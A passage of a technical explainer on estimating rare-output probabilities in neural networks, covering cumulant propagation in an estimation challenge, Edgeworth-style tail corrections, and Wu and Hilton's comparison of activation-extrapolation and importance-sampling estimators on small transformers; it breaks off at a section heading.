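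Some of the best results came from combining the two approaches. Team Puffi's other entry, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, runs the network on the Kerdock directions and corrects the sampled estimates using propagation through the first nine layers, where propagation is still accurate. This lowered the final error by about 18 percent. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) also scored better than plain sampling. Its code has a "control layer", which suggests that it too uses propagation to correct a sampler.

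| Phase 1 entry | Approach | Mean squared error ($\times 10^{-7}$) | Score ($\times 10^{-7}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, combined entry | Kerdock directions corrected by propagation | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| skye_nygaard | Kerdock directions | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* | propagation, probably with sampling | 26 | 2.9 |
| Plain sampling | random inputs | 6.5 | 6.5 |
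| Team Puffi, compressed fourth order | propagation | 27 | 17 |
| Henry | corrected propagation | 59 | 18 |
| Pepper | trained propagation | 150 | 20 |

The Henry score in the table comes from an erratum to the *Phase 1 write-up* and reflects a change in how much compute AIcrowd counts for some operations. None of these entries led the public ranking. After AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly small errors, the top score was $0.18 \times 10^{-7}$, from the entrant ednacob, who had not published a method by mid-August. That entry uses about as much compute as a method with a fixed set of directions, but its error is about five times smaller than the Kerdock design's, so it probably adapts to each network in some way.

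### Where sampling overtakes propagation

The depth at which sampling becomes the better choice depends on the width and the compute budget. jamesrahenry compared a basic propagation method with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths, giving both the same number of FLOPs. At width $n$, this budget allowed $2n$ sampling runs, which take about as much compute as the two matrix products per layer in covariance propagation. With 12 layers, propagation was more accurate at every width. The middle column below lists the depths at which sampling matched its accuracy.

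| Width | Depth at which sampling catches up | Prediction from the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 17 |
| 128 | 24 | (24) |
| 256 | 32 | 34 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 68 |

The conjecture accounts for this pattern fairly well. With $2n$ runs, sampling has a normalized error of $1/(2n)$. Setting this equal to the conjectured error for $K=2$ gives

$$c_2\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2c_2}}.$$

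The crossover depth should therefore double when the width quadruples. The right-hand column uses the measurement at width 128 to set the constant, so only the other four rows test the rule. The measured depths are coarse, but those in all four rows agree with the rule.

With a larger budget, sampling overtakes covariance propagation at a shallower depth, because extra FLOPs make only sampling more accurate. At width 256 and 32 layers, the two methods were about equally accurate with a budget of 512 runs. The Phase 1 budget was 65,000 runs, which makes sampling's squared error about 127 times smaller. Propagation would need a higher order to keep up, and higher orders improve the estimates little at this depth.

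### A wider and shallower network

For Phase 2, AIcrowd set the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16. This lowers $L/n$, the ratio that should determine propagation's accuracy, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as for 4 layers at width 256. AIcrowd said it made this change so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The new budget of $2^{41}$ FLOPs allows 65,536 sampling runs, almost exactly as many as in Phase 1.

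The published third-order algorithm still did not fit. The leading term of its cost is

$$30\,n^3L^2 = 30 \times 2^{30} \times 2^{8} = 3.75 \times 2^{41},$$

or almost four budgets, and the basic version would need about nineteen. Most of this goes on carrying the separate contributions from earlier ReLU layers, of which there are about 15 by the last layers. Handling them still accounted for 95 percent of the FLOPs in the cheaper estimator of 504aldo. One of 504aldo's savings lost no accuracy at all: rearranging the algebra reduced the work for each contribution at each layer from about seven large matrix products to four.

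Propagation then overtook sampling by a wide margin. Covariance propagation alone, which uses 2 percent of the budget, scored $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the best sampling methods from Phase 1. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) described an early hybrid that improved on covariance propagation by a quarter. It averaged the two methods, with 75 percent of the weight on covariance propagation and 25 percent on random sampling, which helps because their errors are largely unrelated. By September, 504aldo's third-order estimator scored $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$, more than fifty times better than the hybrid.

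The leaders at that time had slightly smaller errors than 504aldo and used only about 15 percent of the budget. Their methods were unpublished, and 504aldo could not explain how they handled the old contributions with so little computation. But covariance propagation beat sampling in Phase 2 without any such refinements or fitted constants, which supports the view that the ratio of depth to width made the difference.

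All of these scores come from public leaderboards. The final ranking depends on a separate test with new networks, so that entries tuned to the public networks gain no advantage. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and an entrant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of early December, the organisers do not appear to have published a list of winners or their promised report on the results.

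## Can propagation estimate the probability of a rare output?

Propagation can estimate the probability of a rare output in wide random networks, even when that probability is far too small to estimate by sampling with the same amount of computation. Using about as many FLOPs as 5,695 random runs, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. Sampling that many runs would almost always miss the rare output. The estimates are less accurate for rarer outputs, because a small error in the shape of a distribution becomes a large relative error in its tail.

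### Turning the average into a probability

Wu and colleagues estimate the probability that a neuron's pre-activation $Z$ exceeds a threshold $c$ by replacing the last ReLU with a step function, whose average output is that probability. This only changes the Hermite coefficients used for the last activation function.

Let $Z$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $t = (c-\mu)/\sigma$ be the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. Write $Q(t) = 1 - G(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $t$. The step function's coefficients are

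$$\hat\phi_0 = Q(t), \qquad \hat\phi_k = \frac{\mathrm{He}_{k-1}(t)\, g(t)}{\sigma^k} \quad (k \ge 1).$$

Putting these into the formula for the mean of one activation gives

$$P(Z > c) \approx Q(t) + \frac{\gamma}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,g(t) + \frac{\eta}{24}\,(t^3-3t)\,g(t).$$

Here $\gamma = \kappa_3/\sigma^3$ is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and $\eta = \kappa_4/\sigma^4$ is the excess kurtosis. With $K=3$, the algorithm keeps exactly these three terms.

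The experiment used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers followed by a layer of step functions with $c = 3$. Neurons can exceed the same threshold with very different probabilities because their means differ. In a very wide network of this kind, a pre-activation in the last hidden layer has a standard deviation of about 0.89 over inputs, while the means vary by about 1.1 from neuron to neuron. If we treat the pre-activations as Gaussian, a neuron with mean 0 exceeds 3 on about 4 inputs in 10,000. With a mean of $-1$ this falls to about 3 in a million, and with a mean of $-2$ to about 1 in 100 million.

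### Why tails are harder than averages

Skewness causes the largest absolute error in a Gaussian approximation near the middle of the distribution. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) averages 50 values from a heavily skewed data set. The Gaussian approximation to the probability that this average falls below the mean is off by almost 0.05, about a tenth of the probability itself. Further from the mean, the absolute error shrinks more slowly than the probability, so the relative error grows.

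For large $t$, the skewness term divided by the Gaussian estimate $Q(t)$ grows roughly as $\gamma t^3/6$, because $g(t)/Q(t)$ is slightly more than $t$. With a skewness of 0.1, the term changes the estimated probability of exceeding the mean by about 1 percent. At $t=3$ it raises the estimate from 0.00135 to 0.00194, and at $t=5$ it triples the estimate.

We can check these corrections against a distribution whose tail we can compute. The sum of 400 independent exponential waiting times has a skewness of exactly 0.1, and its mirror image has a skewness of $-0.1$. The table leaves out the kurtosis term, which is small for this distribution.

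| $t$ | Gaussian | With skewness term, $\gamma = 0.1$ | True value, $\gamma = 0.1$ | With skewness term, $\gamma = -0.1$ | True value, $\gamma = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.94 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.00 \times 10^{-3}$ | $0.76 \times 10^{-3}$ | $0.82 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-0.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $0.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
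| 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $16.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $-3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

At three standard deviations, the skewness term removes most of the error in both directions. At five, it still helps when the skewness is positive, but the estimate is only about half the true value. When the skewness is negative, the estimated probability is below zero beyond about $t = 3.9$.

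Kurtosis matters just as much. An excess kurtosis of about 0.04, typical of the second hidden layer at width 256, hardly affects the average output of a ReLU, but it raises the probability of exceeding three standard deviations by 10 percent and nearly doubles the probability of exceeding five. Errors in the variance also have a larger effect in the tail. At $t=5$, overestimating the standard deviation by 1 percent raises the estimated probability by more than a quarter.

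### What a negative probability means

The truncated formula multiplies the Gaussian curve by a polynomial and adds the result to $Q(t)$, and the total can be negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would give a valid probability, but it would hide that the event can still happen. If developers trained a network to reduce the estimated risk, training might push the skewness down until the estimate reached zero while the true probability stayed positive.

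This happens because the algorithm ranks terms by how fast they shrink as the network gets wider, with the threshold held fixed. The full series also contains a term in $\gamma^2$, which the $K=3$ version drops. With a skewness of 0.1, this term adds less than 1 percent of the Gaussian probability at $t=3$. At $t=5$ it adds 1.4 times the Gaussian probability, compared with 2.1 times for the term in $\gamma$. An expansion that works well at one threshold can therefore fail at a higher one in the same network.

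Adding the next order does not always improve the approximation. *Breakdown of Edgeworth Expansion in Finite-Blocklength Regime and Exact Absorption via $q$-Deformation* (2026) gives an example from information theory with 12 symbols from a source that produces one symbol 90 percent of the time. The third-order approximation to the probability density turns negative about 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, and the fourth-order term makes it more negative. The example has far fewer terms than a layer of 256 neurons, so the approximation turns negative much closer to the mean than it would for such a layer.

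Multiplying by a skewness correction, instead of adding one, avoids negative estimates. *Skewness correction in tail probability approximations for sums of local statistics* (Fang, Luo and Shao, 2019) multiplies the Gaussian tail by $e^{\gamma t^3/6}$, which is always positive. For the waiting times at $t=5$, this gives $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$, and the true value is $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$. For the mirror image, it gives $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$, and the true value is $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$. Both estimates are better than those from adding the skewness term, and they use the same information. The published propagation algorithm adds its corrections, so its estimates can be negative.

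The multiplied version also has a limited range. For a sum of $n$ independent, identically distributed terms, the Gaussian tail's relative error is guaranteed to vanish only at thresholds that grow more slowly than $n^{1/6}$. The skewness factor extends this to $n^{1/4}$. Fang and colleagues also simulated a sum with overlapping terms, which counts how often two successes come in a row in 1,500 trials and has a skewness of about 0.138. At four standard deviations above the mean, the simulated probability was 2.8 times the Gaussian value and 36 percent below the corrected one. Their figure for four standard deviations below the mean implies a single hit in a million repetitions, so it is weak evidence about the correction there.

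### The experiment on random networks

The accuracy theorems do not establish how accurate propagation should be in the tail. They cover polynomial activation functions, whereas a step function is discontinuous. They also bound the absolute error. For $K=3$ at width 256, an error of order $n^{-3/2}$, as in the theorems, would be about 0.00024, which is too large to estimate a probability of one in a million. In practice the error can be much smaller, because every correction contains the factor $g(t)$ and so shrinks in the tail.

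Wu and colleagues therefore measured it on networks from 205 random seeds, using the factorized version with $K=3$. They sorted the probabilities into seven groups, each spanning a factor of ten, and divided the root mean squared error in each group by the root mean squared probability. Always guessing zero scores 100 percent on this measure. Monte Carlo sampling with $N$ runs scores about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, which is 100 percent at $p = 1/N$ and 1,000 percent when $p$ is 100 times lower.

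With $N = 5{,}695$, $1/N$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Propagation had a relative error under 30 percent at probabilities around $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, 100 times lower than $1/N$. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to match this accuracy, or 1,100 times the budget. Propagation was more accurate than every baseline down to probabilities around $2 \times 10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$.

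For a Gaussian, these three probabilities correspond to thresholds about 3.6, 4.6 and 5.5 standard deviations from the mean. Making the output 10,000 times rarer therefore moves the threshold by about two standard deviations, and over that range the corrections grow from modest to larger than the Gaussian estimate.

In its own summary, the Alignment Research Center is slightly more cautious, writing that the error is "sometimes" below 30 percent. Relative error also penalizes overestimates far more than underestimates. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 900 percent, while one ten times too low has an error of only 90 percent. Underestimates are more dangerous in a safety test, so a score just below 100 percent is not reassuring.

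### What the baselines isolate

Wu and colleagues compared propagation with four simpler methods:

- Plain sampling counts how often the pre-activation exceeds 3.
- The Gaussian fit uses the sampled runs to estimate the pre-activation's mean and variance, then reports the tail of the matching Gaussian. It resembles a method that Wu and Hilton used on language models.
- The sampled third cumulant adds an estimate of the third cumulant from the same runs and applies the Hermite formula for the step function.
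- The last method always answers zero.

Once the probability fell below $1/N$, propagation did best, followed by the sampled third cumulant, the Gaussian fit, zero and plain sampling.

The Gaussian fit beats plain sampling because it uses every run. Plain sampling counts a run in which the pre-activation reaches 2 as a miss, but that run still helps the Gaussian fit estimate the mean and variance. However, the fit has to assume a shape for the tail. Wu and colleagues found that the Gaussian fit changed little when they computed the mean and variance by propagation instead of sampling, so most of its error must come from the missing third- and higher-order cumulants.

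The sampled third cumulant reduces that error, so skewness is worth including even when its estimate is very noisy. With 5,695 runs, the standard error of a skewness estimate is about 0.033, while the typical skewness in the second hidden layer at width 256 is only about 0.04, though it grows with depth. At $t=5$, a skewness error of 0.033 shifts the estimated probability by about two-thirds of the Gaussian value.

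Propagation computes the skewness from the weights, so its estimate has no sampling noise. Wu and colleagues conclude that it finds the third cumulants more accurately than sampling does. That is probably right, but propagation with $K=3$ also includes an approximate fourth cumulant, which the sampled baseline leaves out by their description. Since a typical excess kurtosis can double a five-sigma probability, some of propagation's advantage may come from the fourth cumulant. A baseline with propagated third cumulants and no fourth would separate the two effects.

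### Where the result stops

At the smallest probabilities, no method was much better than always guessing zero. The table of waiting times suggests a reason. By five standard deviations, the corrected estimate can be half the true value or negative, even when the skewness is exactly right. A higher $K$ might extend the useful range to smaller probabilities in a wide enough network, but Wu and colleagues report this test only for $K=3$.

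The experiment shows that propagation beats ordinary sampling and simple extrapolations from it. The baselines don't include importance sampling, so the experiment doesn't show whether propagation also beats a sampler that searches for inputs likely to cross the threshold. Such a search may well be easy in a small random network with Gaussian inputs, where following the gradient of one pre-activation leads towards larger values.

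The event is also very simple, since it only requires one neuron to cross one threshold. A catastrophe may depend on several conditions at once, as in the three-condition detector described earlier. Unless those conditions are independent, estimating its probability requires the joint tail distribution of several neurons, which the experiment did not test.

Low-order cumulants can describe a tail only if it continues the shape of the rest of the distribution. Suppose a pre-activation is standard Gaussian, except that one input in 100 million sets it to 10. The probability of exceeding 6 is then about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, eleven times the Gaussian value. But such inputs change the skewness by only 0.00001 and the excess kurtosis by 0.0001, which raises the three-term estimate by less than 1 percent. Random weights are very unlikely to produce this behavior, but training or a deliberate attack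 could.

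## Which estimators were compared in language models?

Wu and Hilton tested four estimators in language models, all of which run the model on sampled inputs rather than propagating cumulants through it. Two of them use a method Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the numbers at the end of the network and estimates the rare event's probability from that distribution's tail. The other two use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the event and then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces.

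The models are small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two or four layers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer produces a vector $v$ of 512 activations, and a final matrix turns $v$ into a score, or logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens that could come next. The model always picks the token with the highest logit. The rare event is that it picks one particular target token $t$. If $M_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$ on input $x$, the probability to estimate is

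$$P\big(M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for every } i \neq t\big).$$

Wu and Hilton draw the tokens of each input independently. In one of their eight input distributions, tokens appear as often as they do in Python code, and the last token is always a colon.

### Extrapolation is not propagation

Cumulant propagation and activation extrapolation both replace the true distribution of activations with a simpler one. Propagation computes this distribution from the weights, layer by layer. Activation extrapolation runs the model on thousands of inputs, records the final activations and fits a distribution to them. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis that grew partly out of the same experiments, calls activation extrapolation a hybrid. It uses sampling for all the layers and calculation only for the last step. The method therefore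 loses any benefit of analysing the layers one at a time, and its results are not a test of propagation.

Wu tried estimators based on covariance propagation on these transformers. They performed poorly because the activations are far from Gaussian, especially when the input distribution has few possible values. A transformer first replaces each token with a fixed vector, so a position with 16 possible tokens has only 16 possible starting vectors. The random MLPs, by contrast, had exactly Gaussian inputs.

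The Alignment Research Center reported in its 2024 post on tail risk that layer-by-layer modelling had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments. The post proposes replacing the Gaussian with a sum of many feature vectors whose strengths vary independently. One problem it leaves unsolved is that a fit can describe typical activations well without including a feature that matters only in a catastrophe.

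### Gaussian Logit Difference

The simplest of the four estimators, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), looks at how far the target falls short of winning:

$$\Delta_t = M_t(x) - \max_i M_i(x).$$

The maximum includes the target itself, so $\Delta_t$ is zero when the target attains the maximum and negative otherwise. GLD computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this gap over the sampled inputs, then reports the probability that a Gaussian with these parameters is at least zero. It can therefore give a nonzero estimate even if no sampled input produces the target. For example, if the gap has mean $-10$ and standard deviation 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$.

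In the experiments, Wu and Hilton replaced the exact Gaussian tail with

$$\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\Big)^2 + b\right) + c.$$

With $a = 1/\sqrt2$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the exponential has the shape of the bell curve, which falls off at nearly the same rate as the tail probability. The four constants were chosen to minimize the error over all the target tokens of an input distribution. This requires the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application.

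There is little reason to expect the gap to be Gaussian. Even if every logit were Gaussian, the largest of 48,262 logits would not be, and the token with the largest logit changes from input to input. Wu and Hilton intended GLD only as a baseline.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) also began as an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. In his talk, Hilton explained that the Gaussian described the bulk of the distribution but not the tails. The useful part of the attempt turned out to be that it split each activation vector into two pieces, and QLD keeps the split without assuming that either piece is Gaussian. It works as follows:

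1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the final activations $v^{(1)}, \ldots, v^{(n)}$.
2. Compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, find a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$, and set $u^{(i)} = A^{-1}(v^{(i)} - \mu)$. This step, called whitening, gives the entries of $u$ mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with each other.
3. Choose a direction $d$ of length 1 and split each $u^{(i)}$ into a part along $d$, $a^{(i)} = (d \cdot u^{(i)})\,d$, and the remainder, $b^{(i)} = u^{(i)} - a^{(i)}$.
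4. Combine every $a^{(i)}$ with every $b^{(j)}$, and report the fraction of these $n^2$ combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

Because of the whitening, the two parts are uncorrelated for any direction $d$. Step 4 makes the stronger assumption that they are independent. This is the presumption of independence again, applied once at the end of the network.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent, and the target wins only when each falls in its own most favourable 1 in 10,000. The event then has probability $10^{-8}$, so ordinary sampling with 65,536 runs yields 0.0007 hits on average. But about 6.55 of those runs have a favourable $a$, and about 6.55 others have a favourable $b$. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about $6.55^2 \approx 43$ hits among 4.3 billion combinations, matching the true probability of $10^{-8}$.

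These 43 hits give a less precise estimate than 43 independent hits would, because they reuse the same 13 or so runs. The typical error is about 57 percent, compared with 15 percent for independent hits. An error of 57 percent is still very good for an event this rare. In a case like this, the number of runs needed grows as $1/\sqrt p$ instead of $1/p$.

The gain depends on both parts being about equally unusual. If the event requires a 1-in-100 value of $a$ and a 1-in-a-million value of $b$, its probability is still $10^{-8}$, but 94 percent of the time none of the 65,536 runs contains a suitable $b$, so the estimate is zero.

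Checking 4.3 billion combinations one by one would take far too long. For a fixed $b$, however, each rival token sets one linear condition on the position along $d$, and the positions that satisfy all the conditions form a single interval. QLD sorts the $n$ values of $a$ once and uses binary search to count how many lie in each interval. The total work is nearly proportional to $n$, and most of it is running the model. Splitting the activations into $k$ parts would give $n^k$ combinations, but Wu points out that the interval search relies on one of two parts being one-dimensional. Wu and Hilton also tried treating one of the parts as Gaussian, which can give a non-zero estimate even when all $n^2$ combinations are far from producing the target. This variant did worse than standard QLD.

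### Choosing the direction

For $d$, Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the most likely of the activations that produce the target, because the density of a whitened Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. They chose this direction after trying several others, including the one in which the target's logit rises fastest.

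The shortest vector does not guarantee an even split. If the target had only one serious rival, it would win for every activation on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest vector would be perpendicular to that boundary. Changing $b$ would move the activation parallel to the boundary and never change the winner, so QLD would give exactly the same answer as counting hits among the original runs. QLD can improve on sampling only because the target has many rivals, so the part perpendicular to $d$ also affects which token wins.

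### When the parts are uncorrelated but dependent

Two uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, which can make QLD's estimate too high or too low. Suppose one input in 5,000 makes both parts extreme, and that each part then independently favours the target half the time and opposes it half the time. The random signs make the parts uncorrelated. Each part is favourable on 1 input in 10,000, so QLD again estimates about $10^{-8}$. But both are favourable together on 1 input in 20,000, which is 5,000 times QLD's estimate. About three of the original 65,536 runs would produce the target, but QLD would give each of them the same weight as any other of its 4.3 billion combinations.

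If instead no input has both a favourable $a$ and a favourable $b$, the target never wins, but QLD still estimates its probability of winning at about $10^{-8}$. Excluding such inputs can create a correlation as small as $-0.0001$, much smaller in size than the sampling noise of about 0.004 in a correlation from 65,536 runs. Running the model on more inputs would not correct either error, because the estimate converges to the probability that would hold if the parts were independent.

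Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that QLD's distortion on rare events is mainly overestimation. They attribute it to heavy-tailed activations, in which a few extreme values dominate, because whitening can leave this structure in place. This fits the case of parts that never occur together, where an extreme $a$ from one input can combine with a $b$ from another into an activation that no real input produces.

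### The importance-sampling identity

Importance sampling makes no assumption about the activations. Write $q(x)$ for the probability with which it draws input $x$, $p(x)$ for that input's original probability, and $\mathbf 1[x]$ for a test that equals 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$P(\text{target}) = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf 1[x] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x]\right].$$

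Weighting each hit by $p(x)/q(x)$ and averaging over all the samples gives an unbiased estimate, as long as $q$ assigns nonzero probability to every input that can produce the target.

Suppose the target appears only when two positions in the input hold two particular tokens, each with probability 1 in 10,000. If $q$ raises both probabilities to one half, the target appears in a quarter of the samples. Each of those samples has weight $(0.0001/0.5)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, so the estimate is $0.25 \times 4 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-8}$, which matches the true probability. A thousand samples give a typical error of about 5 percent.

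The best possible $q$ is the original distribution restricted to inputs that produce the target. Every sample would then produce the target and have a weight equal to the unknown probability, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But constructing this $q$ requires already knowing which inputs produce the target. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers, notes that sampling from the ideal distribution is generally intractable.

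Hilton warned against a $q$ that concentrates on a tiny subset of the hits. In the example, suppose a different pair of tokens, just as rare, also produces the target. The true probability is then $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If each run draws a thousand samples from the same $q$, only about one run in 400,000 would include the second pair. Nearly every estimate would be close to $10^{-8}$, half the true value, and nothing in the samples would show that a pair was missing.

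### Reweighting each token separately

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent and changes how likely each one is. If $p_i$ is the original distribution at position $i$, the new one is

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right), \qquad s_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\big[\nabla_{x'} M_t(x')\big]_{i,\,x_i}.$$

The score $s_i$ estimates how much the target's logit would rise if token $x_i$ were placed at position $i$. ITGIS calculates it by representing each position as a list of 48,262 numbers, with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere, and taking the gradient of the logit with respect to these numbers. A higher temperature $T$ weakens the scores' effect. If one token's score is 3 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 20 at $T = 1$, but only 1.35 at $T = 10$.

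The definition is circular, since the scores are averages over $q$ and $q$ depends on the scores. ITGIS therefore builds them up together:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that $q$ starts as the original distribution.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from the current $q$ and run the model on them. Average the hits, each weighted by $\prod_i p_i(x_i)/q_i(x_i)$, to get one estimate.
3. Compute the gradients on the same batch and update the scores with a moving average, in which each earlier batch counts 0.9 times as much as the next.
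4. Recalculate $q$ and repeat from step 2. At the end, return the average of all the estimates.

ITGIS can find tokens that each favour the target on their own, but it has trouble with combinations. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If there are 1,000 equally likely tokens, a $q$ with independent positions can make one matching pair very common, but it then rarely samples the other 999. If it makes all 1,000 matching pairs equally likely, only one sample in 1,000 matches, the same as without importance sampling.

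### Searching with a random walk

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) allows the tokens to depend on each other by scoring the whole input at once:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require a sum over all possible inputs, and there is no simple way to draw from $q$ either. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the inputs, designed so that in the long run it visits each input with frequency $q(x)$. Each step changes at most one token:

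1. Pick a random position $i$ in the current input $x$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the target's logit there.
2. Draw a replacement token $x'_i$ with probability proportional to $p_i(x'_i)\exp(g_{x'_i}/T)$, which gives a proposed input $x'$.
3. Move to $x'$ with probability $r$, or with certainty if $r$ exceeds 1, where

$$r = \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)}$$

and $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Otherwise stay at $x$.

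The unknown $Z$ cancels in $r$. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for prompts that make a chatbot break its rules. MHIS discards the early part of the walk because it still depends on the starting point.

The weights $p(x)/q(x) = Z\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$ still require $Z$, but the same samples can supply it, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[e^{-M_t(x)/T}\big] = \sum_x \frac{p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}}{Z}\,e^{-M_t(x)/T} = \frac1Z.$$

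(The last line of the pseudocode in Wu's thesis prints the weight upside down, while the formula in the text is correct.) Substituting this estimate of $Z$ turns the result into a ratio over the visited inputs:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} e^{-M_t(x)/T}}{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{-M_t(x)/T}}.$$

For example, suppose half of the visited inputs are hits, the target's logit is 15 higher on the hits than on the others, and $T = 1$. The estimate is then about $e^{-15} = 3 \times 10^{-7}$. If the walk never reaches a hit, the estimate is 0, and if it visits only hits, the estimate is 1. The temperature therefore has to be set so that the walk visits both hits and ordinary inputs, although Wu and Hilton report that most of the error in practice comes from steps other than estimating $Z$.

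MHIS can find matching tokens, since changing one token is enough to create a match, which raises the score. But to move from one matching pair to another, the walk must pass through a mismatch with a much lower logit, a step it rarely accepts. At a low temperature, it can stay near one kind of hit for a long time and miss the others.

### What a search cannot find

Both importance-sampling methods need at least one real input that produces the target, and Parulekar and Liu point out that for the rarest targets the search often finds none. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible. But the probability of any particular hash is easy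 to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

Activation extrapolation needs neither a real hit nor the probability of each input, so GLD and QLD could run unchanged on inputs from any source. One set of runs also serves every target token, whereas importance sampling starts a new search for each. But QLD in its current form could not solve the hash example. With 65,536 runs, its smallest non-zero estimate is one combination in 4.3 billion, or $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. The estimate of $10^{-77}$ comes from knowing how the function behaves, and neither GLD nor QLD uses information about how the network computes its final activations.

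## Which language-model estimates were closest to the truth, and why?

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling came closest to the true probabilities, ahead of both methods that extrapolate from activations. That ranking depends partly on a correction they fitted using the true probabilities. In a 2026 re-test without the correction, activation-based methods did better because importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs.

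### The test

Wu and Hilton compared the estimators on all three transformers and all eight input distributions. One distribution consists of random hexadecimal digits, and another starts with the words "He screamed" and continues with random capital letters. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a true probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They measured the true probabilities by running the models on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, while each estimator was limited to about $2^{16}$ runs.

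Even 4.3 billion runs leave some noise in the reference. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ wins about 4.3 times in that many runs, so its measured probability is typically off by about 48 percent. At a probability of $10^{-7}$, the typical error is about 5 percent.

The score is the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, the loss is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

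A perfect estimate scores zero. If the truth is $10^{-7}$, an estimate of $10^{-8}$ costs $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$, while an estimate of $10^{-6}$ costs only $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold underestimate costs the same at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. (The summary of the experiments by ARC prints the ratio upside down. That version would penalize overestimates more, and it would not reward reporting one's average belief about the probability, which is the point of such a rule.)

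Several of the methods often return an estimate of zero, which has infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize the loss. Parulekar and Liu explain that Wu and Hilton fitted these constants by leave-one-out cross-validation, so the correction for each token uses the true probabilities of the other tokens but not its own.

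Besides preventing infinities, this correction can remove a constant error. If a method always gives ten times the true probability, setting $a = 0.1$ makes its estimates exact. The correction can also give a method a low loss on tokens where it returns zero. Suppose a method returns zero for every token below $10^{-7}$, and that these tokens are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale down to $10^{-9}$. Replacing each zero with about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ gives them an average loss of 0.8. The corrected score therefore measures how well a method's outputs could predict the truth after calibration, and a developer with no true probabilities to calibrate on could not get the same accuracy.

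### The ranking

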